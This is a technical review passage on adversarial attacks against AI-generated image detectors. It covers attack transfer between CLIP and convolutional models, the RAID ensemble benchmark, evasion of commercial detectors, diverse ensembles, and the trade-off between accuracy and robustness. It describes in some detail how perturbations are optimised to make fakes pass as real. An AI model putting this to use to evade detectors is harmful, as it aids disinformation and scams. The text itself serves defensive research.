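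## Transferred attacks, the RAID benchmark and combining different encoders

Many attackers don't have the weights of the detector they want to fool. A platform can therefore try to protect its detector by keeping it secret, or by combining detectors with different encoders so that no single perturbation fools them all. Both defences depend on attacks made on one detector transferring poorly to others. Transfer is weak between CLIP and convolutional networks, but attackers can overcome most of this weakness by optimising against several detectors at once.

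### Why attacks rarely cross between families

De Rosa and colleagues made adversarial images against each of their eight detectors and tested them on the other seven. Attacks tailored to the individual image always fooled the detector they were made for, and a universal pattern did so more than 70% of the time. Attacks transferred between convolutional and CLIP-based detectors succeeded much less often, though still up to 46% of the time at the weaker of two attack strengths and 64% at the stronger. Transferred attacks could make fakes look real to convolutional detectors, but against CLIP-based detectors they worked better at making photographs look fake, and only when the distortion was clearly visible.

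The linear approximation gives a reason for the weak transfer. Let g be the gradient of the attacked detector's score and h the gradient of another detector's score. An attack that moves every pixel value by ε along the sign of g shifts the other detector's score by about

ε Σ hᵢ · sign(gᵢ)

If the signs of g and h agree only as often as they would by chance, the terms mostly cancel, as they do for random noise. The same sum can run over spatial frequencies instead of pixels, so a perturbation has little effect on a detector whose gradient is weak at the perturbation's frequencies.

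De Rosa and colleagues measured these frequencies by averaging the spectra of 2,000 perturbations for each combination of attack and detector. Perturbations against convolutional detectors had most of their energy at medium and high frequencies, spread evenly over all directions. Those against CLIP-based detectors were concentrated at lower frequencies, in a cross shape.

The cross comes from the way a vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and applies the same filters to each, so that the perturbation consists of square tiles. In one dimension, a uniform tile P pixels wide has the spectrum

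sin(πPf) / sin(πf)

where f is the frequency in cycles per pixel. This is largest at f = 0 and vanishes at 1/P, 2/P and so on. A square tile's spectrum is the product of a horizontal and a vertical term of this kind, so it fades slowly along the two axes and quickly along the diagonals. De Rosa and colleagues found the regular zeros in their measurements.

They also removed high frequencies from unattacked images. A CLIP-based detector did best with a filter bandwidth of 0.2, while a comparable convolutional detector needed 0.3 to reach a similar level. The two detectors seem to rely on partly different evidence, which is the main argument for combining them.

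Whether two detectors are both convolutional only roughly predicts whether attacks will transfer between them. Attacks transferred easily between a ConvNeXt and two modified ResNet-50s, but not from these three to an ordinary ResNet-50. The ordinary ResNet-50 downsamples the image in its first layer, which removes high frequencies, and the other three don't.

### What a defender can keep secret

Hiding only the small classifier on top of a public encoder gives very little protection. In the gray-box attack by Musso and colleagues, an attacker who trained a substitute classifier on only 100 real and 100 fake images still fooled a CLIP-based detector on 98.5% of the images it had classified correctly. Changing the number of layers in the hidden classifier made almost no difference. Keeping the training data secret helped more, lowering the success rate to 85%, or to 70% if the attacker also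 didn't know how the defender had augmented the images.

Training-free reconstruction detectors such as AEROBLADE have no important component to keep secret. They rely on a generator's autoencoder, and *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) points out that the attacker already has the relevant one because it produced the fake.

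### Attacking seven detectors at once

An attacker who doesn't know the encoder can attack several likely ones together. Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *RAID*, used this approach to build a public benchmark. Its November 2026 version contains 216,000 attacked images. They come from 4,800 photographs and 19,200 images from four text-to-image models, each attacked with three methods at budgets of 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255. The methods are PGD, APGD and the Common Weakness Attack, which was designed to transfer from ensembles. Each attack tries to raise the average loss of seven detectors:

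maximise (1/7) Σ L(fₘ(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Three of the seven detectors use CLIP: UnivFD; RINE, which also uses the encoder's intermediate layers; and a version of DRCT, which trains on photographs regenerated by a diffusion model. The other four are convolutional: CNNSpot, a variant by Corvi and colleagues without the early downsampling, DRCT with a ConvNeXt, and a detector that uses only patches of 9 × 9 pixels.

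Before building the benchmark, Eddoubi and colleagues tested attacks made on single surrogates, then on ensembles of the six detectors other than the target. The table gives AUROC under PGD at 16/255. Its first row is calculated from the relative drops in the paper.

| Attack made on | UnivFD | RINE | DRCT (CLIP) | DRCT (ConvNeXt) | Corvi | CNNSpot | Patch-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
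| No attack | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| UnivFD | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.57 |
| Corvi | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| The six others | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.36 |

An attack on UnivFD severely degrades the other two CLIP-based detectors but barely affects Corvi or CNNSpot. An attack on Corvi leaves UnivFD at 0.82. An attack on the ensemble reverses the ranking of all seven detectors, including those that an attack on a single surrogate from a different family barely affects.

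However, the ensemble always includes at least one model from the target's family. When UnivFD is the target, two of the six surrogates still use CLIP, and the CLIP version of DRCT alone does slightly more damage to UnivFD (0.08) than the whole ensemble (0.12). The advantage of the ensemble is that the attacker doesn't have to guess the target's family.

Testing with PGD also underestimates the threat at small perturbation budgets. At 8/255, the Common Weakness Attack lowered AUROC by an average of 85.7% of its original value, compared with 70.6% for PGD.

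### Detectors outside the ensemble

Eddoubi and colleagues then ran the finished benchmark on nine detectors that had played no part in making it. Their "attack success rate" is not the share of images that fool a detector, as it is for Musso and colleagues. It is the relative drop in AUROC:

(AUROC without attack − AUROC under attack) / AUROC without attack

A detector whose AUROC falls from 0.80 to 0.50 gets a rate of only 37.5%, although it now performs no better than chance. The AUROC after the attack is easier to interpret. These are the results for PGD at 16/255.

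| Detector | No attack | Attacked | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 with registers | 0.85 | 0.75 | 12.6% |
| ViT-Tiny | 0.82 | 0.70 | 14.2% |
| DINOv2 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 14.7% |
| Effort | 0.70 | 0.56 | 20.0% |
| AIDE | 0.78 | 0.60 | 22.1% |
| DDD | 0.89 | 0.67 | 24.9% |
| CoDE | 0.89 | 0.65 | 27.7% |
| DDA | 0.93 | 0.34 | 62.9% |
| OmniAID | 0.78 | 0.15 | 81.1% |

OmniAID and DDA fail badly even though the attack never used them, and DDA was the best of the nine detectors on unattacked images. Effort fell from 0.20 above guessing to 0.06 above it, a moderate drop in absolute terms that removed most of its margin.

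The two DINOv2 detectors, which are linear classifiers on pretrained encoders, are the most robust. Gaussian noise within the same budgets reduced the original seven detectors' performance by 10% to 16%, and RAID's perturbations reduce the DINOv2 detectors' performance by about as much. The perturbations may therefore affect DINOv2 mostly as ordinary noise, though Eddoubi and colleagues don't report the noise test for DINOv2.

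They describe RAID as a necessary but not sufficient test. A white-box attacker with the same budget could always submit the RAID version of an image, so a detector that fails on RAID must also fail under the best white-box attack. A detector that passes has only been shown to resist perturbations made for seven particular detectors. For example, UnivFD with a robust encoder resists attacks probably generated against ordinary detectors, but it failed when Zhang and colleagues attacked it with white-box PGD.

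A failure at a budget of 8/255 is more worrying than one at 32/255, where a moderator might notice that something is wrong with the picture. The attacked images have an average SSIM, a similarity score where 1 means identical, of 0.85 at 8/255, 0.63 at 16/255 and 0.47 at 32/255. Eddoubi and colleagues don't claim that the changes are imperceptible.

The paper's tables for the finished benchmark include no detector with an adversarial defence. Running one on the published images would take less than an hour. UnivFD-R2 would probably do well, but that result would mostly confirm that attacks on ordinary CLIP transfer poorly to RobustCLIP. Adding RobustCLIP to the surrogates would make the test more informative.

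### Detectors built on DINOv2 and DINOv3

Musso and colleagues also found that attacks transfer poorly to DINOv2. Perturbations made on CLIP or on Swin, another vision transformer, fooled a DINOv2-based detector on only 8% to 10% of the images it had classified correctly, compared with about 56% between CLIP and Swin. The low rate somewhat understates the attacks' effect on DINOv2, because its AUROC still fell from 0.83 to between 0.60 and 0.65. Many scores must have moved a long way without crossing the threshold.

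DINOv2 thus offers some protection against attackers who use other encoders, but much less against those who use DINOv2 itself, as its AUROC of 0.32 under white-box PGD shows. Its weights are public, so an attacker could add it to the ensemble.

DINOv3 has become a stronger choice than CLIP for unattacked images. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* compared frozen encoders, each with the same type of classifier, on five generators absent from training. The average AUROC was 0.988 with DINOv3, 0.947 with DINOv2 and 0.881 with CLIP. The paper's main robustness test covers JPEG and WebP compression, downscaling, noise and blur.

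Cozzolino and colleagues tested a DINOv3-based detector in a similar way. It was stable under resizing and JPEG compression, and missed noticeably more fakes only under strong blur or noise. They also passed photographs through Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, which adds some generator traces without changing the content. The share that the detector recognised as real fell only from 97.9% to 95.5%.

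None of this measures resistance to an attacker. Noise lowered the AUROC of the seven RAID detectors by at most 16%, while the ensemble attack with the same budgets lowered it by 65% to 87%. There seems to be no published adversarial test of a DINOv3-based detector.

An experiment by Cozzolino and colleagues suggests that such an attack might work in the low frequencies. They combined the low frequencies of a photograph with the high frequencies of its regenerated copy, and vice versa. The scores depended mostly on the low frequencies, and replacing just the lowest ones could move an image from fake to real. Compression largely preserves low frequencies, so a perturbation there might survive an upload. But low-frequency perturbations against CLIP didn't transfer well to DINOv2, so an attacker would probably need DINOv3's own gradients.

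### After compression, and on commercial detectors

Mavali and colleagues tested whether transferred attacks still work on social networks. They attacked each of UnivFD, Corvi and both versions of DRCT at 8/255, using the other three detectors as surrogates, and then applied the medium and high degradation described earlier. Their main table doesn't match their detailed results for the three image sources. The values below are AUROCs averaged over the four detectors.

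| Attack | Main table: none | Medium | High | Detailed results: none | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.001 | 0.164 | 0.500 | 0.140 | 0.427 | 0.540 |
| Diverse Input | 0.000 | 0.015 | 0.282 | 0.020 | 0.087 | 0.435 |
| Universal | 0.076 | 0.410 | 0.528 | 0.368 | 0.554 | 0.551 |
| Query-based | 0.738 | 0.657 | 0.571 | 0.649 | 0.645 | 0.571 |

The findings summarized in the paper's introduction come from the main table, but the later discussion of undegraded images uses averages from the detailed results. The two sets of figures agree for UnivFD but differ for the other detectors. Under the ensemble attack, for example, Corvi's AUROC is 0.000 in one and 0.503 in the other.

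This pattern would arise if the main table reused the images made to fool UnivFD. Those images were made with the other three detectors as surrogates, so testing the images on those three would amount to a white-box attack. Reuse would also explain why the query-based attack has no effect on Corvi in the main table (0.864, compared with 0.854 without an attack), because the attack would have queried UnivFD, not Corvi. If this guess is right, the detailed results are the better measure of transfer.

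After medium degradation, the Diverse Input attack still leaves an average AUROC of only 0.087, compared with 0.801 for unattacked images. High degradation weakens the attack more, but it also worsens detection of unattacked images, lowering AUROC to 0.559 for Corvi and 0.468 for the ConvNeXt version of DRCT, while UnivFD remains at 0.897.

Mavali and colleagues criticise RAID for not testing such processing, but its November 2026 version does. JPEG compression at quality 75 reduced the relative drop at 16/255 from 86.5% to 45.2% for UnivFD, but only from 87.0% to 83.2% for Corvi. These figures include any harm from the compression itself, which may be why Corvi seems to benefit so little.

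Commercial detectors are a more realistic test of whether secrecy protects a detector, because outsiders don't know their design. Mavali and colleagues ran the Diverse Input attack on all four of their detectors and submitted the images to HIVE, a widely used service. On 200 images, HIVE's AUROC fell from 0.989 to 0.868 at 4/255 and 0.766 at 8/255. The share of fakes it caught at a 5% false positive rate fell from 99% to 62% at 4/255 and 30% at 8/255, and the company confirmed the results.

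A larger perturbation didn't always help fakes pass. On the Chameleon images, at HIVE's recommended threshold, the service caught 72% of fakes at 4/255 and 82% at 8/255, but it recognised fewer of the real photographs at 8/255. Mavali and colleagues suggest that HIVE treats strong noise itself as a sign that an image is synthetic. However, the test had only about 50 fakes, so the difference in detection is five images.

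Eddoubi and colleagues tested HIVE and a competitor, Sightengine, on 50 fakes before and after an attack. HIVE's accuracy fell from 60% to 44%, and Sightengine's fell from 66% to zero. HIVE had done much better on the unattacked images in the other study, perhaps because the RAID images are crops of only 256 × 256 pixels. Both samples are small, but the attacks worked without access to either service's model.

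### Combining unlike detectors

If attacks on CLIP rarely fool convolutional networks, a platform could run both and flag an image when either classifies it as fake. This should help against an attacker with a single surrogate. In the RAID experiments, Corvi had an AUROC of 0.93 on images made to fool UnivFD. But an attacker who expects both types can attack both, which is how RAID was made. Kim and colleagues went further and optimised each perturbation against a weighted sum of scores from twelve detectors, including convolutional, frequency-based and transformer-based ones.

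A simple calculation shows how much unlike detectors can add. Suppose that n detectors have gradients g₁ to gₙ of equal length ‖g‖, all at right angles to one another, and that the attacker has to move each score by γ. The shortest perturbation that does this is

δ = (γ / ‖g‖²) · (g₁ + … + gₙ), with length √n · γ / ‖g‖

An attacker therefore needs a change only twice as large to fool four detectors with nothing in common as to fool one. The ordinary UnivFD failed at changes of about a quarter of a brightness step. By the same reasoning, withstanding changes of eight steps, about 31 times as large, would take 31 squared, or nearly 1,000, such detectors.

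Diversity can be more useful against an attacker who has to search by sending queries. *D4* describes an ensemble designed for this case. It converts the image into frequency components and divides them among four adversarially trained ResNet-50s, so that no two networks share a component. The split works because generator traces are spread widely over the spectrum, and a classifier can detect them with as little as 6% of the components. The ensemble distributes the components most sensitive to attack evenly, so that no network is especially easy to attack.

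If an image counts as fake whenever at least one of n such networks flags it, then in theory the number of independent directions in which an attack works falls by a factor of n. In the earlier example with a budget of 8/255, four networks would leave 61 directions instead of 247. That makes a blind search harder, but an attacker who can use gradients needs only one direction.

The experiments used fake bedroom images from a latent diffusion model, with up to 50,000 queries per image and an L2 budget of 10. The table gives average precision on unattacked images and the share of fakes that evaded detection under the most successful of six attacks.

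| Detector | Average precision, no attack | Highest evasion rate |
|---|---|---|
| EnsembleDet, three convolutional designs | 100% | 100% |
| ARDD-AT, two convolutional designs and a transformer, adversarially trained | 100% | 97% |
| One network with all frequencies, adversarially trained | 98% | 93% |
| *D4*, four networks with separate frequencies | 93% | 28% |

Using different architectures gave almost no protection here, even when one was a transformer. Dividing the input worked much better, though average precision was five points lower than with the single network. The attacks were also expensive, at an estimated $50 to $75 per image, and a platform could block users who send thousands of similar queries. But the paper leaves white-box attacks to future work and doesn't test RAID-style transferred attacks. An attacker could train a similar four-part ensemble as a surrogate.

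An ensemble can also inherit the weakness of one member, since an attacker only has to fool that member when no other recognises the fake. The *D4* ensemble recognised ProGAN images poorly, with an average precision of 59%, so the paper combined it with CNNSpot, which was trained on them. This raised the average precision to 100%, but it also raised the evasion rate from 28% to 63%.

The same problem would affect a combination of CLIP and a convolutional network on heavily compressed images, where the convolutional detectors in Mavali and colleagues' tests performed close to chance. Flagging an image on a single detector's vote also raises more false alarms. Two detectors that each wrongly flag 5% of photographs would together flag 9.75% if their errors were independent. An attacker who wants to discredit a real photograph also has to fool only one of them.

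Combining encoders that already resist small changes looks more promising. In the video tests by Cakiroglu and colleagues, a typical fake evaded a detector with the RobustCLIP encoder trained at 4/255 at a budget of 3.9/255. By the √n rule, combining four equally robust detectors with unrelated gradients would double this budget to about 7.8/255. The real gain would be smaller because encoders fine-tuned in the same way probably share many weaknesses. Robust versions of CLIP and DINOv2 would be a natural pair to test first.

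## Weighing clean accuracy against robustness

Most of these defences lower accuracy on unattacked images, which may be nearly all the images a detector receives. Whether the loss is acceptable depends on how often people submit attacked images. By one study's figures, UnivFD performs better overall with a robust encoder even if nobody attacks it, but by another's it performs worse at any realistic attack rate.

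### The break-even share of attacked images

Let q be the share of images that someone has attacked, C a detector's accuracy on unattacked images and R its accuracy on attacked ones. Its overall accuracy is

(1 − q)C + qR

Suppose a defence changes C₀ and R₀ to C₁ and R₁. The clean loss is C₀ − C₁ and the robust gain is R₁ − R₀. The defence raises overall accuracy when q × robust gain exceeds (1 − q) × clean loss, which means

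q > clean loss / (clean loss + robust gain)

A defence that loses 5 points of accuracy on clean images and gains 45 on attacked images raises overall accuracy if more than 10% of images are attacked. All four accuracies (on clean and attacked images, with and without the defence) must be measured at the threshold that the detector would use in practice.

The break-even share is the proportion of images that must be attacked for the defended and undefended detectors to be equally accurate overall. If a defence lowers clean accuracy from C₀ to C₁, and the undefended detector's accuracy under attack is R₀, the break-even share is at least (C₀ − C₁)/(C₀ − R₀), because the defended detector's accuracy under attack can't exceed its clean accuracy. If attacks reduce the undefended detector's accuracy to 0%, this minimum equals the fraction of clean accuracy lost by adding the defence.

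The calculation requires the undefended detector's clean accuracy, which robustness papers often leave out. *VanillaBench* (2026) gives the example of a robust model with 84% clean accuracy, which could have lost 2 points or 10. With a robust gain of 50 points, the break-even share would be about 4% for a 2-point loss and 17% for a 10-point loss.

### Opposite recommendations for the same defence

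Mavali et al. and Zhang et al. both report the undefended baseline. The table applies the formula to their accuracies at a budget of 8/255. Losses and gains are in percentage points.

| Change of detector | Test | Clean loss | Robust gain | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnivFD to UnivFD-R2 | Mavali, PGD | −1.8 | 63.6 | pays at any share |
| UnivFD to UnivFD-R4 | Mavali, PGD | 3.2 | 67.5 | 5% |
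| UnivFD-R2 to UnivFD-R4 | Mavali, PGD | 5.0 | 3.9 | 56% |
| UnivFD-R2 to UnivFD-R4 | Mavali, Diverse Input | 5.0 | 9.0 | 36% |
| UnivFD to UnivFD-R2 | Zhang, GenImage, PGD | 12.0 | 11.2 | 52% |
| UnivFD to UnivFD-R2 | Zhang, ProGAN, PGD | 17.8 | 3.4 | 84% |

Based on the figures from Mavali and colleagues, a platform should switch to UnivFD-R2 even if it expects no attacks, but should choose UnivFD-R4 only if it expects attacks on a third to a half of all images. Based on the figures from Zhang and colleagues, it should keep the ordinary detector unless most images are attacked. With AutoAttack, the shares of attacked images at which switching breaks even in Zhang and colleagues' figures rise to 59% and 90%.

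The retest is even less favourable to UnivFD-R2 than these shares suggest, because at every attack rate either the ordinary UnivFD or a coin toss would be more accurate. With 52% of the GenImage images attacked, both detectors would be right only about 44% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. UnivFD-R2 beats a coin toss only when fewer than 43% of images are attacked, and at those rates the ordinary UnivFD is more accurate. The same holds on ProGAN, where the limit is 40%.

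The disagreement comes from both the clean loss and the robust gain. Combining the retest's clean loss on GenImage with the robust gain that Mavali and colleagues measured gives a break-even share of 16%. Their robust gain probably applies to attackers who don't know about the new encoder, while the retest's applies to attackers who can use the encoder's gradients.

Image compression also changes the result. On the heavily degraded images, the ordinary UnivFD scores 53.9% under PGD and UnivFD-R2 scores 66.3%, a gain of only 12.4 points. Without an attack, UnivFD-R2 scores 77.1% on degraded images. For the ordinary UnivFD, Mavali and colleagues report 78.5% in one table and 82.7% in another, so the break-even share of attacked images is 10% or 31%, respectively.

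### How UnivFD-R2 can be both better and worse on clean images

UnivFD-R2 has higher clean accuracy than the ordinary UnivFD but a lower AUROC, which measures how well a detector ranks synthetic images above real ones at any threshold. The ordinary UnivFD ranks images better, but its accuracy is lower because its decision threshold is less well chosen.

Comparing the detectors at equal false-alarm rates removes this effect. If each detector's threshold were set so that it wrongly flagged 5% of real photographs, accuracy on a balanced test set would be 80.5% for the ordinary UnivFD, 78.7% for UnivFD-R2 and 74.7% for UnivFD-R4. UnivFD-R2 now loses nearly 2 points of clean accuracy.

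The AUROC values for the three image sources also allow a rough estimate of the best possible accuracy. If real and fake scores follow bell curves of equal width, the best threshold gives an accuracy of

Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUROC)/√2)

where Φ is the normal distribution function. Averaged over the sources, that is about 85% for the ordinary UnivFD and 82% for UnivFD-R2. UnivFD-R2 is already at its estimated best, while the ordinary detector could gain four or five points from better thresholds. UnivFD-R2 would then pay only if about 5% of images were attacked. That is still a low share, but developers should adjust the old detector's threshold before concluding that the new encoder costs nothing.

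### When attackers alter only fakes

Mavali and colleagues attacked equal numbers of real and fake images, but most attackers probably want a fake to pass as real. *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection* (2026) models this case by perturbing only synthetic images, and it confines the perturbation to a band like the caption area of a meme.

If one upload in a hundred is fake and nobody attacks real photographs, then q, the share of uploads that are attacked, is at most 1%. That is below the 5% at which UnivFD-R4 breaks even. But accuracy on a balanced test set is the wrong measure for such a platform, because it gives real and fake images equal weight.

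A better comparison gives both detectors the same false-alarm rate and counts only the fakes they catch. At 5% false alarms, UnivFD-R2's detection rate on unattacked fakes is 3.5 points lower than the ordinary UnivFD's. Under PGD, UnivFD-R2 catches 31.1% of attacked fakes and the ordinary UnivFD catches none, so UnivFD-R2 catches more fakes overall when more than 10% of them are attacked. This break-even share is 17% under the Diverse Input attack. For UnivFD-R4, the break-even shares are 26% under PGD and 28% under Diverse Input. These shares are probably too high, because the published detection rates under attack appear to use thresholds set on attacked photographs, which score higher than untouched ones.

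The best data for this calculation come from the video tests by Cakiroglu and colleagues, because their white-box attacks look credible. On videos from recent commercial generators, the robust detector lost 4 points on unattacked fakes and gained 30.4 points under attack at 2/255. It is therefore more accurate on fakes overall if attackers alter more than about 12% of them.

When most uploads are real photographs, a small difference in false-alarm rates can easily determine which detector makes fewer errors. Among 10,000 uploads with 100 fakes, one extra percentage point of false alarms adds 99 errors. The defence would have to catch 99 more of the 100 fakes to offset them. With these proportions, a platform would have to consider a missed fake many times worse than a false alarm to accept even a small rise in false alarms.

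Some attackers want false alarms, for example to discredit a genuine photograph. In the test of the commercial detector HIVE, it recognised 82.0% of Chameleon photographs as real at a budget of 4/255 and 69.4% at 8/255. A platform worried about this should calculate a separate break-even share for real photographs.

### Costs in different deployments

Mavali and colleagues suggest that news sites may need to catch every fake, while less interactive platforms can put ordinary usefulness first. A newsroom checks few pictures and can have a person review each warning, so it can accept the extra false alarms that come with a lower threshold. A social network that checks every upload can't accept them, because even a 1% false-alarm rate would produce a huge number of warnings.

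The likelihood of an attack also depends on how the detector is used. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that practical systems mostly process natural examples, so designers may be tempted to forgo robustness if it reduces accuracy. That is reasonable for holiday photographs, but less so for identity checks or political images, where a person submitting a fake has more reason to attack the detector. Mavali and colleagues recommend concentrating detection on harmful uses such as scams and disinformation. A platform could do this by running the ordinary detector on all uploads and a robust one on the small group where attacks are most likely.

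The attack rate q is hard to measure, and it can change once a defence is deployed. A platform may not notice successful attacks, because the detector classifies them as ordinary photographs. A standard attack almost always works against an undefended detector, which encourages more people to try it. A robust encoder may stop casual attackers, but those who remain are more likely to know about the encoder and use its gradients. Deploying it could therefore reduce both the attack rate and the gain in robust accuracy.

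This makes the low break-even shares unreliable as forecasts. Based on the figures from Mavali and colleagues, UnivFD-R4 improves overall accuracy when more than 5% of images are attacked. If informed attackers reduced its accuracy to 11%, as on GenImage in the retest, its robust gain would drop from 67.5 points to about 9 and its break-even share would rise to 27%.

The loss in clean accuracy also depends on the image generator. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the ordinary UnivFD trained on ProGAN images had 98.8% accuracy on ProGAN but about 64.5% on GenImage and 54.6% on Stable Diffusion 1.4. When the ordinary detector is so close to guessing, a defence can't reduce its accuracy much further. A break-even share measured on familiar generators may therefore overstate the loss on new ones, though a detector with accuracy near 55% is of little use with or without the defence.

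### Whether the trade-off is unavoidable

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that on some tasks a classifier can't have both high clean accuracy and high robustness. In their example, the label y is +1 or −1, and one feature equals y with probability p, such as 95%. Many other features are very noisy, each with mean ηy, where η is small, but averaging enough of them identifies the label more than 99% of the time.

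An attacker who can change every feature by 2η shifts the averages of the weak features from ηy to −ηy, so that they look exactly like those of the other class. Any classifier that trusts them now gets the attacked example wrong. To get it right, the classifier must side with the strong feature when the two kinds of evidence conflict. But then it also makes mistakes on the 5% of unattacked examples whose strong feature is misleading. The theorem states that a classifier with clean accuracy 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

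δ · p/(1 − p)

If the strong feature matches the label 95% of the time (p = 0.95), a classifier that is 99% accurate on clean data can't exceed 19% accuracy under attack. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without an attack.

The bound also gives a break-even share of attacked data. The best overall accuracy it allows is (1 − q)(1 − δ) + qδp/(1 − p), which rises with δ only if q is greater than 1 − p. In this example, giving up the weak features is worthwhile once more than 5% of the data are attacked. Generator traces resemble the weak features because each is faint but together they are informative, while content and style are closer to the strong feature. If content alone identified fakes only 70% of the time, the break-even share would be 30%.

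Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) give a starker example in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, which introduced TRADES. They divide a line into stripes of width ε with alternating labels. The best ordinary classifier makes no errors on clean data, but an attacker can move any point into a neighbouring stripe, so the classifier's robust accuracy is 0%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has 50% accuracy with or without an attack. CNNSpot behaved almost exactly like this second classifier after PGD-AT on ProGAN images.

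The paper also splits robust error into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

The weight in the TRADES loss sets the balance between natural error and boundary error. Natural error is the share of clean examples that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that an attacker can push across the decision boundary.

Training on a mixture of clean and attacked images offers a similar choice, and the proportions can be set to reflect the expected attack rate. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) tested this on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. Giving clean images more weight raised a larger network's clean accuracy from 94.19% to 94.56% but lowered its accuracy under 8/255 attacks from 48.27% to 46.63%. Both figures improved with a smaller network, so better training can sometimes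 avoid the trade-off.

Yang and colleagues argue that the trade-off isn't inherent in real image classification. They measured the largest pixel difference between images of different classes in four datasets, and found that even the closest pairs were generally three to seven times as far apart as the usual attack budget, apart from a few duplicates and noisy images. If every pair of real and fake images differs by at least 2r, the score

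f(x) = (distance to nearest real image − distance to nearest fake) / 2r

classifies every image correctly, and no change smaller than r can reverse its sign. The distances here are to all possible images of each class, not just those in a training set. Tsipras and colleagues' example has no such gap, because its noisy features overlap.

Yang and colleagues attribute the loss of clean accuracy to current training methods. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, raised the clean accuracy of a TRADES model on photographs of house numbers from 91.85% to 94.10% and its accuracy under PGD from 54.37% to 62.41%. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) proves that training with additional unlabelled data removes the trade-off in noiseless linear regression. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy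 in adversarial training* (2026) cites Nakkiran's alternative explanation, that the classifiers are too simple. That could apply to UnivFD, which trains only a linear layer.

The argument from class separation is weaker for synthetic images than for dogs and cats. A test set of unrelated photographs and fakes would probably pass the same distance check, but a photograph and its regenerated copy can be much closer together. The gap between all possible photographs and fakes could therefore be far smaller than in a test set. Nobody appears to have measured this gap for detectors.

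### A bound for image detectors

Saberi, Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors*, derived a trade-off specifically for detectors. They add random noise of size σ to an image's internal features and call the detector (σ, α)-robust if its verdict stays the same with probability at least 1 − α. They measure the distance between real and fake images with the Wasserstein distance W, the smallest average distance that the features of real images would have to move to match those of fakes. For Gaussian noise, let

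ψ = erf(W / (2√2 σ))

where erf is the Gauss error function. This ψ limits how well any detector can separate the noisy features. It is 0 when the classes coincide and approaches 1 when they are far apart compared with the noise. The theorem is

AUROC ≤ (ψ − ψ²/2)/(1 − α) + (1 + 2α − 2α²)/(2(1 − α))

With α = 1%, the limit is about 0.97 if W is twice σ, 0.83 if W equals σ and 0.69 if W is half of σ. If W is more than about 2.6σ, the limit exceeds 1 and has no effect. If better generators make fakes more like photographs, W shrinks and a detector has to give up either accuracy or robustness to noise.

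The proof's weak point is that AUROC covers every possible threshold, while the definition of robustness describes a detector with only one. The proof therefore requires the verdicts to be stable at all thresholds, which is a much stronger condition. The same reasoning gives a safer result for a single threshold, where accuracy on a balanced test set can't exceed (1 + ψ)/2 + α. With α = 1%, this limit is 85% when W is twice σ and 70% when they are equal, so the trade-off remains.

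The bound applies to random noise in the detector's features, while an adversarial attack changes pixels in the worst possible direction. Saberi and colleagues show that small pixel changes can move a ResNet-18's features a long way, so a detector that tolerates feature noise may still fail under PGD. W also depends on the encoder. A better encoder could move real and fake images further apart without making the features more sensitive to pixels, which would improve both accuracy and robustness. The theorem therefore doesn't establish a fixed amount of clean accuracy that a detector must lose to resist pixel attacks.

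Their experiments used faces from FaceForensics++, a collection of manipulated videos. They froze the earlier layers of a ResNet-18 and a VGG-16 and trained the remaining layers with different amounts of feature noise. AUROC fell as the detectors became more robust to noise. This agrees with the theorem, but Yang and colleagues' objection applies here too, because the drop in AUROC could come from the training method. Freezing the earlier layers also prevented the networks from learning features that separate the classes more widely. A stronger test would train the whole network and measure W along with accuracy under a pixel attack.
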